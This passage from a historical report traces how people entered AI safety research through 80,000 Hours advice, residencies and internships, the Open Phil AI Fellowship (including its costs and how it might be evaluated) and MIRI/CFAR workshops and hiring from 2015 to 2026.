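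Some readers also objected to how much attention AI received. In the discussion *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?*, one commenter found it slightly disingenuous of Todd to have pointed out that only two of the nine priority paths were directly about AI safety. A staff member acknowledged that the past year's material had been "particularly heavy on AI" and expected AI's share to fall over the next few years. Any reduction did not last. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus more on AGI, and by June 2026 its website listed eight AI-focused career paths.

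### How the advice changed after 2019

In the October 2021 review, a PhD was again the usual first step for researchers, though engineers could still train in industry instead. 80,000 Hours suggested that readers ask whether they had a chance of getting into a top-five graduate school in machine learning. It considered this a good test of whether they could get a job at a leading research centre, but not a requirement. The test was stricter than the top-20 standard of 2015.

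The organisation relaxed its advice for engineers. In a note added to Olsson's guide in February 2022, it said that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and that newcomers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. Leike also changed his advice, saying in a later interview with 80,000 Hours that researchers did not need a PhD, and that anyone thinking of starting one might not have time to finish before the problem became urgent.

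80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* explains that by August 2026 the two routes led to different jobs. Strong software engineers could apply immediately for jobs carrying out experiments, even without a background in machine learning. People who could get into a top-ten machine learning PhD programme were on track to lead research, and the vast majority of research leads had a doctorate. The organisation also passed on tests from employers, including one from Google DeepMind's safety team, which had said it would probably want to interview engineers who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Ziegler did something similar in 2018, although he reproduced several algorithms in that time.

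In 2017, Wiblin described a field with money to spend and too few researchers. By 2026, 80,000 Hours said jobs were still hard to get, but now because the field had too few managers to supervise the skilled people it needed. Newcomers might therefore need years to build the experience employers wanted.

80,000 Hours also became more worried about the employers it had once recommended. Olsson's guide had sent readers to OpenAI, DeepMind and Google. 80,000 Hours later added a link to the guide with the warning that working at a leading AI laboratory "might cause harm". In the 2023 article *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, it wrote that many jobs at these companies could do a lot of good by reducing risks from AI, but that there was a risk of substantial harm "in some cases". In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80000_Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote that events over the following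 year had increased their concern. Their overall view was "it's complicated", because the answer depended on the company and the job.

The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, is more cautious. It describes "some roles" as having high potential, where the earlier version said "many roles", and it no longer limits the risk of substantial harm to "some cases". The organisation still considers these companies an important option for people who want to reduce catastrophic risk, and one of the best places to gain experience with AI, but it advises readers to avoid some of the jobs there.

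## Residencies and internships, 2016–2019

Olsson's guide suggested a one-year residency to people whom safety teams had turned down. Residencies were one of several kinds of short paid post open to people without a PhD. Google and OpenAI trained newcomers in machine learning generally, and some later moved into safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's centre at Berkeley, offered internships in safety research, as did FHI and DeepMind.

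| Post | Length | Pay | Places | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain Residency | 12 months | Paid | 27 in 2016, 35 in 2017 | Mentors from Google Brain |
| OpenAI Fellows | 6 months | Similar to selective software internships in the Bay Area | 6 in each of the first two classes | One OpenAI researcher each |
| OpenAI Scholars | 3 months | $7,500 a month | 8 in 2018 | At least an hour's video call a week |
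| CHAI internship | About 12 weeks | Basic living expenses | At least 9 across 2017 and 2018 | One PhD student each |
| FHI internship | At least 2.5 months | Paid | A few | An FHI researcher |

### General training at Google and OpenAI

Google Brain launched its residency in October 2015, and the first class arrived the following June. In *Google Brain Residency Program*, Dean and Phillips (2017) wrote that some residents had just finished a bachelor's degree, while others had a PhD or years of industry experience. The residents came from fields ranging from computer science to biology and worked with mentors who shared their interests.

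Metz and Liu (2017), in *The Google Brain Residency Program*, counted more than 30 papers at leading venues after one year, or more than one per resident. By Batty's standard of one or two papers, a year at Google could make someone a strong applicant for a PhD. Many of the first class stayed at Google Brain, and others started PhDs at universities such as Stanford and Berkeley. Melody Guan, whose background was in statistics, physics and chemistry, had planned a PhD in statistics but chose computer science at Stanford after her residency.

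Most of the residents' research made AI more capable. For example, Barret Zoph used one neural network to design others, and Azalia Mirhoseini worked on very large networks that save computing by using only some of their parts for each input. But residents could also work on questions that mattered for safety. Google's list of the second class's publications included one on an algorithm that keeps a learning robot away from situations it cannot undo, which addresses a form of the safe exploration problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". By November 2019 the programme had nearly 100 residents in nine locations, according to *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* (Meckley, 2019). The programme was many times larger than any safety team, but residents interested in safety still had to find a suitable mentor themselves.

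OpenAI's Fellows programme was much smaller. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) invited applications from people with no formal background in AI research. Fellows spent two months studying a set curriculum and writing a research proposal, then four months carrying it out. Hall (2018) wrote in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* that each of the first six had gone "from a machine learning beginner to core OpenAI contributor". "Beginner" overstated their inexperience, because applicants had to show past projects or substantial self-study. All six wrote or contributed to papers.

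The programme also served as a long job trial. OpenAI gave priority to applicants who could stay on full-time and hired some of the first class. In May 2019 it announced that it had hired all six members of the second class.

OpenAI's Scholars programme aimed instead to bring in people from groups underrepresented in science and engineering. Scholars could study from home, because many people with families or other obligations could not move to the Bay Area for a residency. Applicants had to be able to program in Python and understand some calculus and linear algebra. OpenAI's selection criteria included whether the grant would help an applicant achieve something otherwise out of reach. Nadja Rhodes, a software developer at Microsoft, had applied unsuccessfully to several companies' residencies before she became a Scholar, according to Synced's *OpenAI Scholars Initiative Promotes Diversity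 in AI* (2018).

Each Scholar received a stipend of $22,500 over three months and $25,000 in cloud computing credit. OpenAI reported that all eight were going on to work or teach in machine learning. Geoffrey Irving of the safety team mentored one of them, Dolapo Martins, but the programme aimed to diversify machine learning as a whole and did not direct Scholars towards safety.

### Internships in safety research

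CHAI expected more of its interns at the start. In an early joint call for applicants, CHAI and MIRI required a piece of technical writing and a one- or two-page research proposal aimed at a particular adviser's interests. They expected to choose mostly PhD students, along with exceptional undergraduates and master's students who had already done research. Advisers would guide the research but not teach the background.

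Each intern then pursued a separate project, with advice from a PhD student from first idea to publication, according to CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019). Interns also attended seminars and saw what life as a PhD student was like. In December 2019 the centre's assistant director wrote on LessWrong that CHAI relied partly on word of mouth to find applicants (martinfukui, *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15*, 2019). That probably favoured people who already knew someone in AI safety.

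The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had lighter requirements. In its 2018 call, it asked for a background in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or a related field, and considered research experience desirable but not essential. Applicants sent a CV and a short statement. Previous interns had built a software library for inferring goals from behaviour and had studied how a person could teach a reinforcement learning system. Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student at Imperial College London who modelled animal behaviour, arranged to start at FHI under Owain Evans in January 2018, which let him try safety research without giving up his doctorate.

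DeepMind also took interns, and people trying to enter AI safety saw it as an option alongside FHI and CHAI. A later advertisement, DeepMind's *Research Scientist Intern 2023 (Safety)*, describes the work as finding ways current and future AI systems might fail and developing solutions with the laboratory's research scientists.

### From a short post to a safety job

Beth Barnes went from her CHAI internship to a job at DeepMind, and Chris Cundy went from his to a PhD at Stanford's AI laboratory. Another CHAI intern, Alex Turner, was lead author of the 2019 IJCAI workshop paper on avoiding unnecessary changes, which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote. The internship let Turner meet and work with people who were already publishing on the subject.

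Matthew Rahtz had prepared much as Olsson recommended. In April 2018, he wrote on his blog, *Amid Fish*, about the lessons he learned from reproducing a deep reinforcement learning paper. He told CHAI that the internship had left him with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable". Newcomers can learn to program a published algorithm alone, but learning which problems are worth solving is harder without talking to people who have tried them.

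Sam McCandlish entered AI safety less directly, through the first class of OpenAI Fellows. According to OpenAI, his project on efficient training showed that researchers can predict the trade-off between the amount of experience a system needs and its training time. He became a machine learning researcher through the fellowship and met future colleagues there, but it did not train him specifically in safety. In 2021 he, Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, an AI company that made safety part of its purpose, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk.

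Other students arranged to work with safety researchers outside these programmes. Evan Hubinger, who finished a bachelor's degree at Harvey Mudd College in 2019, did theoretical safety research with Paul Christiano at OpenAI before becoming a research fellow at MIRI, according to a CV kept by Longterm Wiki.

These careers show that people entered AI safety through these routes, but not how often. CHAI named nine interns from its first two years but said where only two of them went next. Most of its interns had already done research, so some would probably have entered the field without the internship.

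### Too few supervisors

The safety internships were cheap. CSER's *Summer Research Internship*, a comparable post in Cambridge in 2019, paid £502.26 a week, or about £6,000 for twelve weeks. Open Philanthropy's first grant to CHAI would have covered more than 100 such stipends a year if the centre had had no other costs. Yet the largest intern class CHAI had taken by May 2021 consisted of 13 interns and three other collaborators (CHAI, 2021).

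Mentors were harder to find. A mentor has to help choose a problem small enough to finish, explain what others have already tried, notice when the work is going wrong and read the drafts. Graduate students at CHAI did this while working on their own doctorates. The centre had about 25 PhD students in 2020, or roughly two for each intern it took. OpenAI's eight Scholars needed about 100 hours of mentoring over the summer of 2018, even at the minimum of one hour a week each, and OpenAI found some of the mentors outside the company.

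Few people could supervise safety research, because the laboratories' safety teams were small. Leike told Wiblin and Harris in March 2018 that he had to stop himself from trying to do everything that needed doing. Time spent on beginners would have left him less for his own research. He considered the shortage of skilled people much larger than the shortage of money. Universities could not easily supply more skilled people, because the move to industry had left fewer professors to train students.

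A funder could pay for another intern within weeks, but training another supervisor took years. Interns who stayed in the field might eventually supervise others, so accepting very few interns also slowed growth in the number of supervisors.

In early 2018 McGrath and five other organisers proposed a camp designed to make better use of experts' time (McGrath, Pasek and colleagues, 2018, *AI Safety Research Camp*). About 20 newcomers would work in teams of three to five, online for several months and then in person for two weeks. An expert would spend a few hours helping each team choose its question and a few more commenting on its draft paper. The organisers' enquiries suggested that researchers would probably agree to this much, but that a continuing commitment would be harder to get. Money was easier to find for this project, and two funders had already covered the main costs of a smaller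 trial camp in Gran Canaria.

*Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* describes a later programme in which Hubinger mentored more people than he otherwise would have, with help from SERI, a Stanford organisation concerned with existential risk. Supervisors were still scarce in late 2025, when MATS Research, a nonprofit that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees reported that even organisations with money could not take on many juniors, because each senior researcher could supervise only a few well.

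### What an employer learns in three months

When Leike applied to DeepMind, candidates usually took a quiz on computer science, mathematics, statistics and machine learning. A quiz cannot show how someone behaves when an experiment has failed for three weeks and nobody knows why. Leike thought researchers had to be comfortable with questions that nobody could answer yet, whereas undergraduate degrees mainly reward understanding and remembering existing knowledge. He recommended a supervised research project, at university or in an internship, to find out whether someone was suited to the work.

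Interviewers can also turn away good candidates. One researcher told Google DeepMind that it had rejected him for a general internship in 2016 after several interviews. He applied again the next year and got the internship, which led to a full-time offer. He may have improved in the meantime, but he had also met researchers during his first attempt and felt encouraged enough to reapply.

The employers MATS interviewed in 2025 trusted having worked with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague who had, more than interviews, qualifications or even publications. They had so little time for supervision that hiring the wrong person was a serious setback. An internship gave them weeks to see how quickly someone worked, how clearly they explained their results and how they took criticism.

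Internships also let people judge whether safety research suited them, and those who decided it didn't would have lost only a few months. Neel Nanda was considering a career in quantitative finance when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, which helped him find an internship at FHI. He did two more within a year, at DeepMind and at CHAI, where he interned in 2021. By trying three different approaches to safety research, he found that he could imagine making a career of it.

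The people MATS interviewed said that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who worked well only under close supervision. This is partly because a good mentor supplies much of the judgement, by choosing a manageable question and warning the intern away from dead ends. OpenAI's Fellows had six months and wrote their own proposals, so their mentors could see more of how they chose problems.

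Short deadlines also affect the choice of research. McGrath and colleagues expected their teams to extend existing papers instead of looking for completely new approaches, because they needed a question that several people could answer in a few months. They thought this was acceptable because participants could take greater risks later in their careers. An intern who spent the summer on a difficult new idea might have no results, and a supervisor would have trouble telling whether the intern or the idea was at fault.

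## The Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018–2019

In May 2018 Open Philanthropy began funding up to five years of a PhD through the Open Phil AI Fellowship. Unlike internships, in which interns spent a summer on safety research under someone already doing it, the fellowship let students choose their own subjects. Dewey, who investigated the grants, saw PhD students as one of the fastest sources of new experts. The first two classes had 15 members in total, most of whom worked on mainstream machine learning topics.

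### Terms and selection

Open Philanthropy paid each fellow's tuition and fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year and $10,000 a year for research expenses, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020). Funding lasted from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, so a student chosen before starting got five years and a third-year student got three. Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists the same stipend and research funding for the round that closed in October 2019.

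Fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out which kinds of research would be most valuable and act on their own conclusions, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* pages for the 2018 and 2019 classes. Open Philanthropy also wanted the fellows to form a community, and planned gatherings once or twice a year where they could hear about each other's work and meet researchers with similar interests.

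It chose the fellows on four criteria:

- academic excellence;
- technical knowledge;
- careful reasoning;
- a wish to centre their research on the large effects AI could have in the long term.

Most prestigious fellowships look for the first three criteria. The fourth, an interest in AI's long-term impacts, was specific to this one, but it did not require applicants to think AI was dangerous. Open Philanthropy itself said that AI would most likely bring large improvements in human well-being, though it also saw significant risks. A student who mainly hoped that AI would speed up medical progress could honestly claim such an interest.

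By 2020 applicants could come from any country and study any topic within AI. The published criteria did not require them to work on alignment, to have published on safety or to believe that AI might cause a catastrophe. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a call for applicants sent to a mailing list for women in machine learning, Bergal (2021) also welcomed students who already had funding but liked the programme's mission and community.

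Open Philanthropy separately funded students who already shared its concerns. In 2018 it recommended about $159,000 in scholarships for two AI researchers, as part of what it called an effort to support "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers" in technical AI safety. "Value-aligned" here means sharing the funder's goals. The fellowship's criteria did not require this, so it could reach people whom the scholarships would have missed.

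### Competition and cost

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Acceptance rate | Estimated total | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | Under 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | Under 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | – | 10 | – | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | 1.3% | $1,300,000 | $260,000 |
| 2022 | – | 11 | – | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

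The totals are estimates because they depended on future tuition fees and exchange rates. Open Philanthropy revised the 2018 figure upwards from the $1,135,000 that Good Ventures still lists. For 2021, Open Philanthropy lists four fellows and $1,000,000 but describes five people. The table follows Good Ventures, which lists five fellows and $1,300,000.

The fellowship's acceptance rate was about a third of the 12% rate for Future of Life Institute grants in 2015. By 2021 the number of applicants had more than doubled and the class had shrunk, so about one in 80 applicants got in.

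The cost per fellow rose by 63% between the first two classes, probably because of who won rather than more generous terms. Three of the seven 2018 fellows were at European universities, where tuition is generally lower, compared with one of the eight in 2019. Some of the 2018 fellows were also well into their doctorates. If they received the same stipend and research money as later fellows, $50,000 a year before tuition, the $178,000 per fellow would have covered at most three and a half years. At least four of the 2019 fellows were in the first two years of their doctorates or had not yet started.

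The first 15 fellowships cost $3.57 million, a little over a quarter of the combined cost of the six large grants to professors. An entire fellowship cost $238,000 on average, less than the $300,000 that AI Impacts assumed for one year of a safety researcher's work in industry.

### What the first 15 fellows studied

Three fellows worked mainly on robustness. Aditi Raghunathan at Stanford wanted to prove that a learning system would stay reliable and fair even when an adversary tried to mislead it. Andrew Ilyas at MIT was interested in building robust systems and understanding the principles behind modern machine learning methods. Julius Adebayo, also at MIT, looked for guarantees about privacy, bias, and performance in conditions unlike those a system had trained on. The last of these is the problem of distributional shift from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

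Ruth Fong and Pratyusha Kalluri worked on interpretability. Fong, at Oxford, studied how to understand and explain what deep networks represent internally. Kalluri, at Stanford, tried to find conceptual reasoning in models or train them to have it, and hoped this would contribute to a "more radical and equitable AI future".

Felix Berkenkamp at ETH Zurich designed reinforcement learning methods for robots that must learn without exceeding their physical limits. His work was close to safe exploration, another of the concrete problems, and he wanted theoretical guarantees that a robot would stay safe while it learned. Siddharth Karamcheti, who was about to start at Stanford, wanted to build agents that understand language, work with people and act safely in different environments.

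Lydia Liu at Berkeley studied fairness and the social effects of algorithms, including who gains and loses when an algorithm's decisions change the conditions it operates in. Raghunathan and Adebayo also had some interest in fairness.

Other fellows were trying to make AI more capable. Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon had built Libratus, the first program to defeat top human players at no-limit poker, and was working on strategic reasoning when players cannot see all the relevant information. Aidan Gomez at Oxford was looking for ways to scale a single neural network towards hundreds of tasks and trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. He was also interested in the risks of machine learning's applications. Michael Janner, about to start at Berkeley, wanted machines to solve problems as flexibly as people do.

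Three more fellows worked on general methods or human language. Chris Maddison, a doctoral student at Oxford and a research scientist at DeepMind, developed tools for statistical inference and optimisation. He had been a founding member of the project behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Max Simchowitz at Berkeley studied learning problems in which a system's choices affect the data it receives next. Jon Gauthier at MIT built computational models of how people acquire and understand language, partly to define better objectives for language systems.

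Only Smitha Milli at Berkeley described her aim as alignment. She wanted to make systems "more value-aligned", for example by having them learn what users prefer even when the users behave irrationally. She already knew the subject before the fellowship, having co-organised a Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop in 2017, and Dragan was one of her two supervisors.

On a generous count that includes fairness and interpretability, nine of the 15 fellows (three of seven in 2018 and six of eight in 2019) worked on something relevant to safety. None of their published biographies mentions human extinction, superintelligence or any other catastrophe, but the biographies are short, and colleagues who found such talk embarrassing could read them. Applicants had to show an interest in AI's long-term impacts, so they may have written about them more openly in their applications.

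### Later classes and the end of the programme

In the 2022 class, at least six of the 11 fellows wrote of aligning AI with human values, people's preferences or what its operators want. Some of this change came through the Future of Life Institute, which had its own fellowships and split the cost of five members of the class equally with Open Philanthropy. Four of those five described their work as alignment, compared with two of the other six. (If the $1,840,000 covers only Open Philanthropy's share, a full fellowship cost about $216,000 that year, not $167,000.)

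By then, students who wanted to write a thesis on alignment could also find sympathetic supervisors in far more places than in 2018. Lauro Langosco and Usman Anwar were studying at Cambridge under David Krueger, the former Montreal student. Cassidy Laidlaw was studying at Berkeley under Russell and Dragan.

The 2022 class was apparently the last. Open Philanthropy lists no later class among its grants, and it did not include the fellowship in the programmes it advertised to applicants in 2023. It does not seem to have announced the end or given a reason. Individuals could still apply for education funding, but through a programme for people who wanted to put themselves in a position to improve the long-term future. That wording would have attracted effective altruists more than a student like Brown or Simchowitz.

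### Whether the fellowship changed anyone's research

Open Philanthropy had good reason not to tell students what to study, because experts disagreed about which safety research was useful. Its own advisers had disagreed with each other about parts of Percy Liang's plans. A funder might therefore do better to pick careful thinkers and let them look for good problems than to require them to work from a list that could soon be out of date.

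Strict conditions would also have changed who applied. A fellowship only for alignment research attracts students who are already convinced of its importance, along with some who relabel their existing projects, as the Future of Life Institute had feared in 2015. Under Open Philanthropy's terms, Simchowitz could apply without disguising his research, though he might still have been tempted to exaggerate his interest in the long term.

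The fellows' reputations may also have helped. Brown and Maddison had each won a best paper award at NIPS, and Liu and Simchowitz had each won one at ICML. If students of that standing accepted money from a funder worried about AI risk, other students could see the worry as less eccentric, whether or not the fellows changed topic.

The case against the fellowship is that such students would have done the same research anyway. Brown had built Libratus before he was selected, and Berkenkamp was already designing safe learning methods. Liu held a Microsoft fellowship, Maddison had his post at DeepMind, and Gomez was a student researcher at Google Brain. Universities and companies competed for people like these. If a fellow's work didn't change, Open Philanthropy had mostly funded research that somebody else would have paid for. In Gomez's case, it also helped fund research on scaling, which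 people worried about catastrophic risk had reason to regard as harmful, although $291,000 was very little compared with what companies spent on it.

The fellowship may also have indirectly supported people Open Philanthropy did not choose. When a student has a fellowship, the supervisor does not have to pay that student from a research grant and can use the grant to take on someone else. Part of the programme's effect may therefore have been to add a few machine learning students who worked on whatever their supervisors preferred.

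A fellowship could still make a difference to someone who already had funding. Facebook's 2018 fellowship covered tuition, $37,000 a year and up to $5,000 for conference travel, for two years, according to AlphaGamma, a website that lists opportunities for young professionals. Open Phil's extra $3,000 a year would hardly change anyone's research, but funding to the end of the fifth year might. A student with five years of security can spend a year on an unfamiliar problem that may lead nowhere, without the pressure to produce papers soon that comes with two-year funding.

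Independent funding also frees students from the work they would otherwise do for their stipend, usually teaching or a project named in the supervisor's grant. They still need the supervisor to discuss ideas, read drafts and write recommendations, so few would choose a topic the supervisor thought pointless. Students could use the freedom most easily if their supervisor already cared about safety. Milli's supervisor, Dragan, did, but that also meant Milli needed the freedom least.

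The gatherings could have influenced fellows even without the funding, by introducing them to people who took catastrophic risk seriously. But Open Philanthropy could have invited 15 students to a meeting for far less than $3.57 million. Paying for their doctorates as well makes sense if the award persuaded busy, successful students to attend regularly, or if the money gave them freedom they would not otherwise have had.

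Comparing applicants who narrowly won the fellowship with those who narrowly missed it could help settle the question. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) proposes this method, called regression discontinuity, for evaluating shorter training programmes. It uses the scores that selectors give applicants. People just above and just below the cutoff are much alike, so if those just above it later do much more safety work, the programme probably caused the difference. Students who narrowly missed this fellowship probably found other funding, so the method would directly address the disputed point by comparing doctorates done as a fellow with doctorates funded in ordinary ways.

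Thomas-Walters suggested checking who was working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision. PhD fellows would still be students then, so the check has to come later. Even 2019 fellows who were just starting their PhDs when selected would have reached the end of their fifth year by 2024, so the comparison is now possible. The small number of fellows is a harder problem. If six of the first 15 fellows went on to work mainly on safety, compared with three of the 15 best rejected applicants, the fellowship would appear to have doubled the rate, but the gap could easily be chance. Even with all five classes, a difference of 16 of 41 against 8 of 41 would be only borderline statistically significant.

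A second test would be to compare the topics of each fellow's papers, before and after selection, with those of other students under the same supervisor. This comparison matters because alignment became a more popular subject over these years, and a fellow who moved towards it in 2022 may only have been following the wider trend.

Asking the fellows is simpler but less reliable, since people rarely know what they would have done without an award and may feel grateful for it. Asking whether they would have joined the community without the money could still be useful. When MATS put a similar question to its alumni, 30% of those who answered said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated were the most likely to have entered alignment research on their own.

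Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a comparison of its AI fellows with rejected applicants. None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit, which did not include the fellowship, had published one either. Open Philanthropy may know more than it has released, since someone from MATS wrote in a reply to Thomas-Walters that the funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, had carried out several detailed evaluations of MATS and never shared them publicly.

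## Workshops and hiring by MIRI and CFAR, 2015–2020

MIRI was recruiting for its own research, which few people elsewhere were doing, whereas Open Philanthropy let its fellows choose what to study. MIRI preferred to spend days or weeks with candidates before offering them a job. MIRI and CFAR ran summer programmes together for mathematicians from 2015 and shorter workshops for programmers from 2018. By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had lost hope in the main project they wanted the programmers for.

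### Summer programmes for mathematicians

After the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, MIRI expected more people to take an interest in alignment and prepared to grow. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), it wanted to ease its "talent bottleneck" by finding more people who could do its style of research. It held six summer workshops on open problems and, with CFAR, ran a three-week Summer Fellows Program for mathematicians and computer scientists. CFAR had the idea for the programme late, and at first said it would go ahead only if it found at least 14 good participants. The programme was free and had no formal prerequisites, though CFAR looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge.

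MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) describes a problem that shows why MIRI wanted mathematicians, since someone could make progress on it without ever having trained a neural network. A reasoning system often has to act on mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, so it needs sensible probabilities for them. If a calculation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two answers should add up to at most 1. And after seeing enough digits of π, the system should guess that 8s and 3s are equally common, even without a proof. In 2015 MIRI's researchers found one method that met the first requirement and another that met the second, but the two methods seemed incompatible.

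MIRI credited the summer 2015 events with two job offers. One went to Scott Garrabrant, who was finishing a mathematics PhD at the University of California, Los Angeles, and was among the most impressive of the summer fellows, according to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015). The other went to Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer whom MIRI already knew, since he had attended its earliest workshops and worked with the institute several times.

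The 2015 fellows programme eventually supplied one full-time and two part-time researchers, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). MIRI hired four full-time researchers in 2015 and one of its original three moved to another role, so its research team grew from three people to six.

The second programme, in June 2016, lasted 16 days and had 14 attendees, who ranged from undergraduates to start-up founders and assistant professors. It had four phases:

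1. a four-day CFAR retreat, followed by a rest day;
2. a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda;
3. three days of research in groups, followed by another day off;
4. three days of other activities, including forecasting practice, individual conversations with MIRI researchers and planning for future work.

MIRI described hiring as a useful by-product of the program, whose main purposes were to teach problem-solving and mathematical intuition to computer scientists and to give them a crash course in MIRI's research. For people already working on safety, MIRI held a separate 22-day colloquium with FHI that summer. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, and Russell, Dietterich and Christiano gave talks. Some participants, including David Krueger, built small test environments for studying safety problems in reinforcement learning.

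The fellows programme's acceptance rate fell from 40% in 2017, when it received 50 applications for 20 places, to less than 18% in 2018, when it received more than 170 for 30. MIRI described the 2018 programme as more mathematical than the previous one and better at starting lasting collaborations. Six people doing ten-week internships at MIRI also attended. The fifth programme, in August 2019, had 31 participants, according to CFAR's *August Newsletter*. They attempted their own research, wrote blog posts about it, and heard Christiano and Andrew Critch describe their research plans.

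### Why MIRI turned to programmers

In late 2017 MIRI (2017) publicly sought exceptional software engineers, preferably with machine learning experience. It wanted "programming ability and value alignment" and offered to pay good candidates whatever salary they needed. In its December newsletter, MIRI (2017) reported that it had hired the first members of an engineering team and planned to double its research staff over the next two years.

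Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained the change in November 2018. Previously, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician. Since then, Soares, Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein had developed new lines of research that involved building software to test their ideas. Good engineers from many backgrounds could help with this, and they were much easier to find than the mathematicians.

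The new research was still far from ordinary machine learning. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the network's numbers to reduce its errors. This can produce a capable system whose reasoning nobody understands. MIRI was looking for another way to build capable systems, so that their workings would be transparent from the start. It thought that making existing networks more reliable would not be enough, because an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

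Soares called the immediate aim "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 had muddled ideas about it, but later mathematicians worked out clear concepts that an ordinary student can now learn. He thought ideas such as "optimisation" were similarly muddled, and that researchers needed to clarify them before they could aim a powerful system at a chosen goal. He admitted that most people outside MIRI would probably see no practical use in the work.

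MIRI was also in a hurry because many of its staff were alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing. It had money to spend, since two anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum had each given it about $1 million.

MIRI looked for recruits mainly among functional programmers, who build programs out of mathematical functions. It wrote much of its code in Haskell, a functional language popular with people who enjoy abstract mathematics. Applicants had to be about as good as a top programmer at Google, but they did not need a PhD, research experience or, by 2018, any background in machine learning. In November 2018 MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, and used the announcement to invite other functional programmers to apply. Kmett would mostly pursue his own project, which was outside MIRI's core research.

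### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

MIRI met many of its candidates at workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which it ran with CFAR from February 2018. MIRI held eight in 2019, and one of the organisers said there were usually about nine a year, with around 15 participants each. According to MIRI's page for prospective participants, the workshops took place in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, a two-hour drive from Berkeley. Participants paid nothing, and MIRI covered their travel from anywhere in the world.

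CFAR (2019) reported that about half the material covered reasoning and half covered the alignment problem. The reasoning exercises included "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a belief that would change both their minds. In "circling", members of a group tried to describe what they were feeling as they talked. The AI sessions covered forecasting and competing views of the technical problem, including Christiano's. In one session, a MIRI researcher compared the computing power of brains with that of machines and suggested that a supercomputer might soon simulate the whole course of evolution. He then asked the participants what was wrong with his argument.

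The recruiter invited only people he considered "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar". MIRI admitted that his judgement was arbitrary, and said the workshops were meant to do more than find its own staff. The rule required technical skill, but not knowledge of AI safety or concern about it. One workshop included both a participant who was doing a related PhD and people who had come out of curiosity.

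CFAR had tried something similar in September 2016, when it used a Future of Life Institute grant to run a single workshop for machine learning researchers. The workshop covered most of CFAR's standard reasoning course and added a day on alignment. The later workshops spent more time on AI, or on reasoning errors common in discussions of it, and had fewer participants to leave more time for individual conversations.

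| | Workshop for ML researchers | AI Risk for Computer Scientists | MIRI Summer Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | September 2016 | 2018 to early 2020 | Every summer, 2015–2019 |
| Organiser | CFAR | MIRI and CFAR | MIRI and CFAR |
| Length | Standard CFAR workshop plus a day | 4–5 days | 2–3 weeks |
| Participants | About 23 | About 15 each time | 14 in 2016, 31 in 2019 |
| Main content | Reasoning skills | Reasoning skills and AI risk, about equally | Reasoning skills and MIRI's mathematical research |

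By December 2019 MIRI had hired six people who had attended the workshops for computer scientists. Including those six, 12 participants had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, some of them at FHI, Ought or OpenAI. CFAR believed that the workshop had helped cause nine of these moves. There had been about 16 workshops by then, so if each had 15 different participants, about 240 people had attended. On that estimate, 5% took a safety post and just under 4% did so partly because of the workshop. The final figure may be higher, because CFAR had found that people often changed careers a couple of years after a workshop. However, three of the 12 had already left their posts, two of which were internships.

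The workshops took up about a third of CFAR's staff time. CFAR acknowledged that its staff regularly burned out. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left since it began, five gave burnout as a substantial reason. CFAR also acknowledged that neither it nor its participants could say with much confidence what would have happened without a workshop, so the figure of nine is only an informed guess.

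### Five engineers instead of ten

At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to add around ten research staff in two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, one of them on a six-month trial, and a ninth was due to start in February, which would bring the research team to 20. MIRI said it usually found new staff and trial employees through the workshops for computer scientists.

In November 2018 the recruiter wrote that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could, but would probably hire about ten over the next year. A year later it had hired about five. His forecast covered only engineers and a single year, which is how MIRI could miss it and still nearly meet its official target.

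He gave several reasons for the shortfall. He had come to think MIRI needed better programmers than he first supposed, because small differences in ability led to large differences in how much people got done. The work was abstract, and MIRI's Haskell code used techniques that made strong programmers faster and more accurate but slowed down anyone who had trouble learning them. MIRI also had few managers, so engineers had to understand the whole project, choose their own tasks, and be comfortable with little supervision. He thought with more managers, MIRI could have hired engineers who were excellent in other ways.

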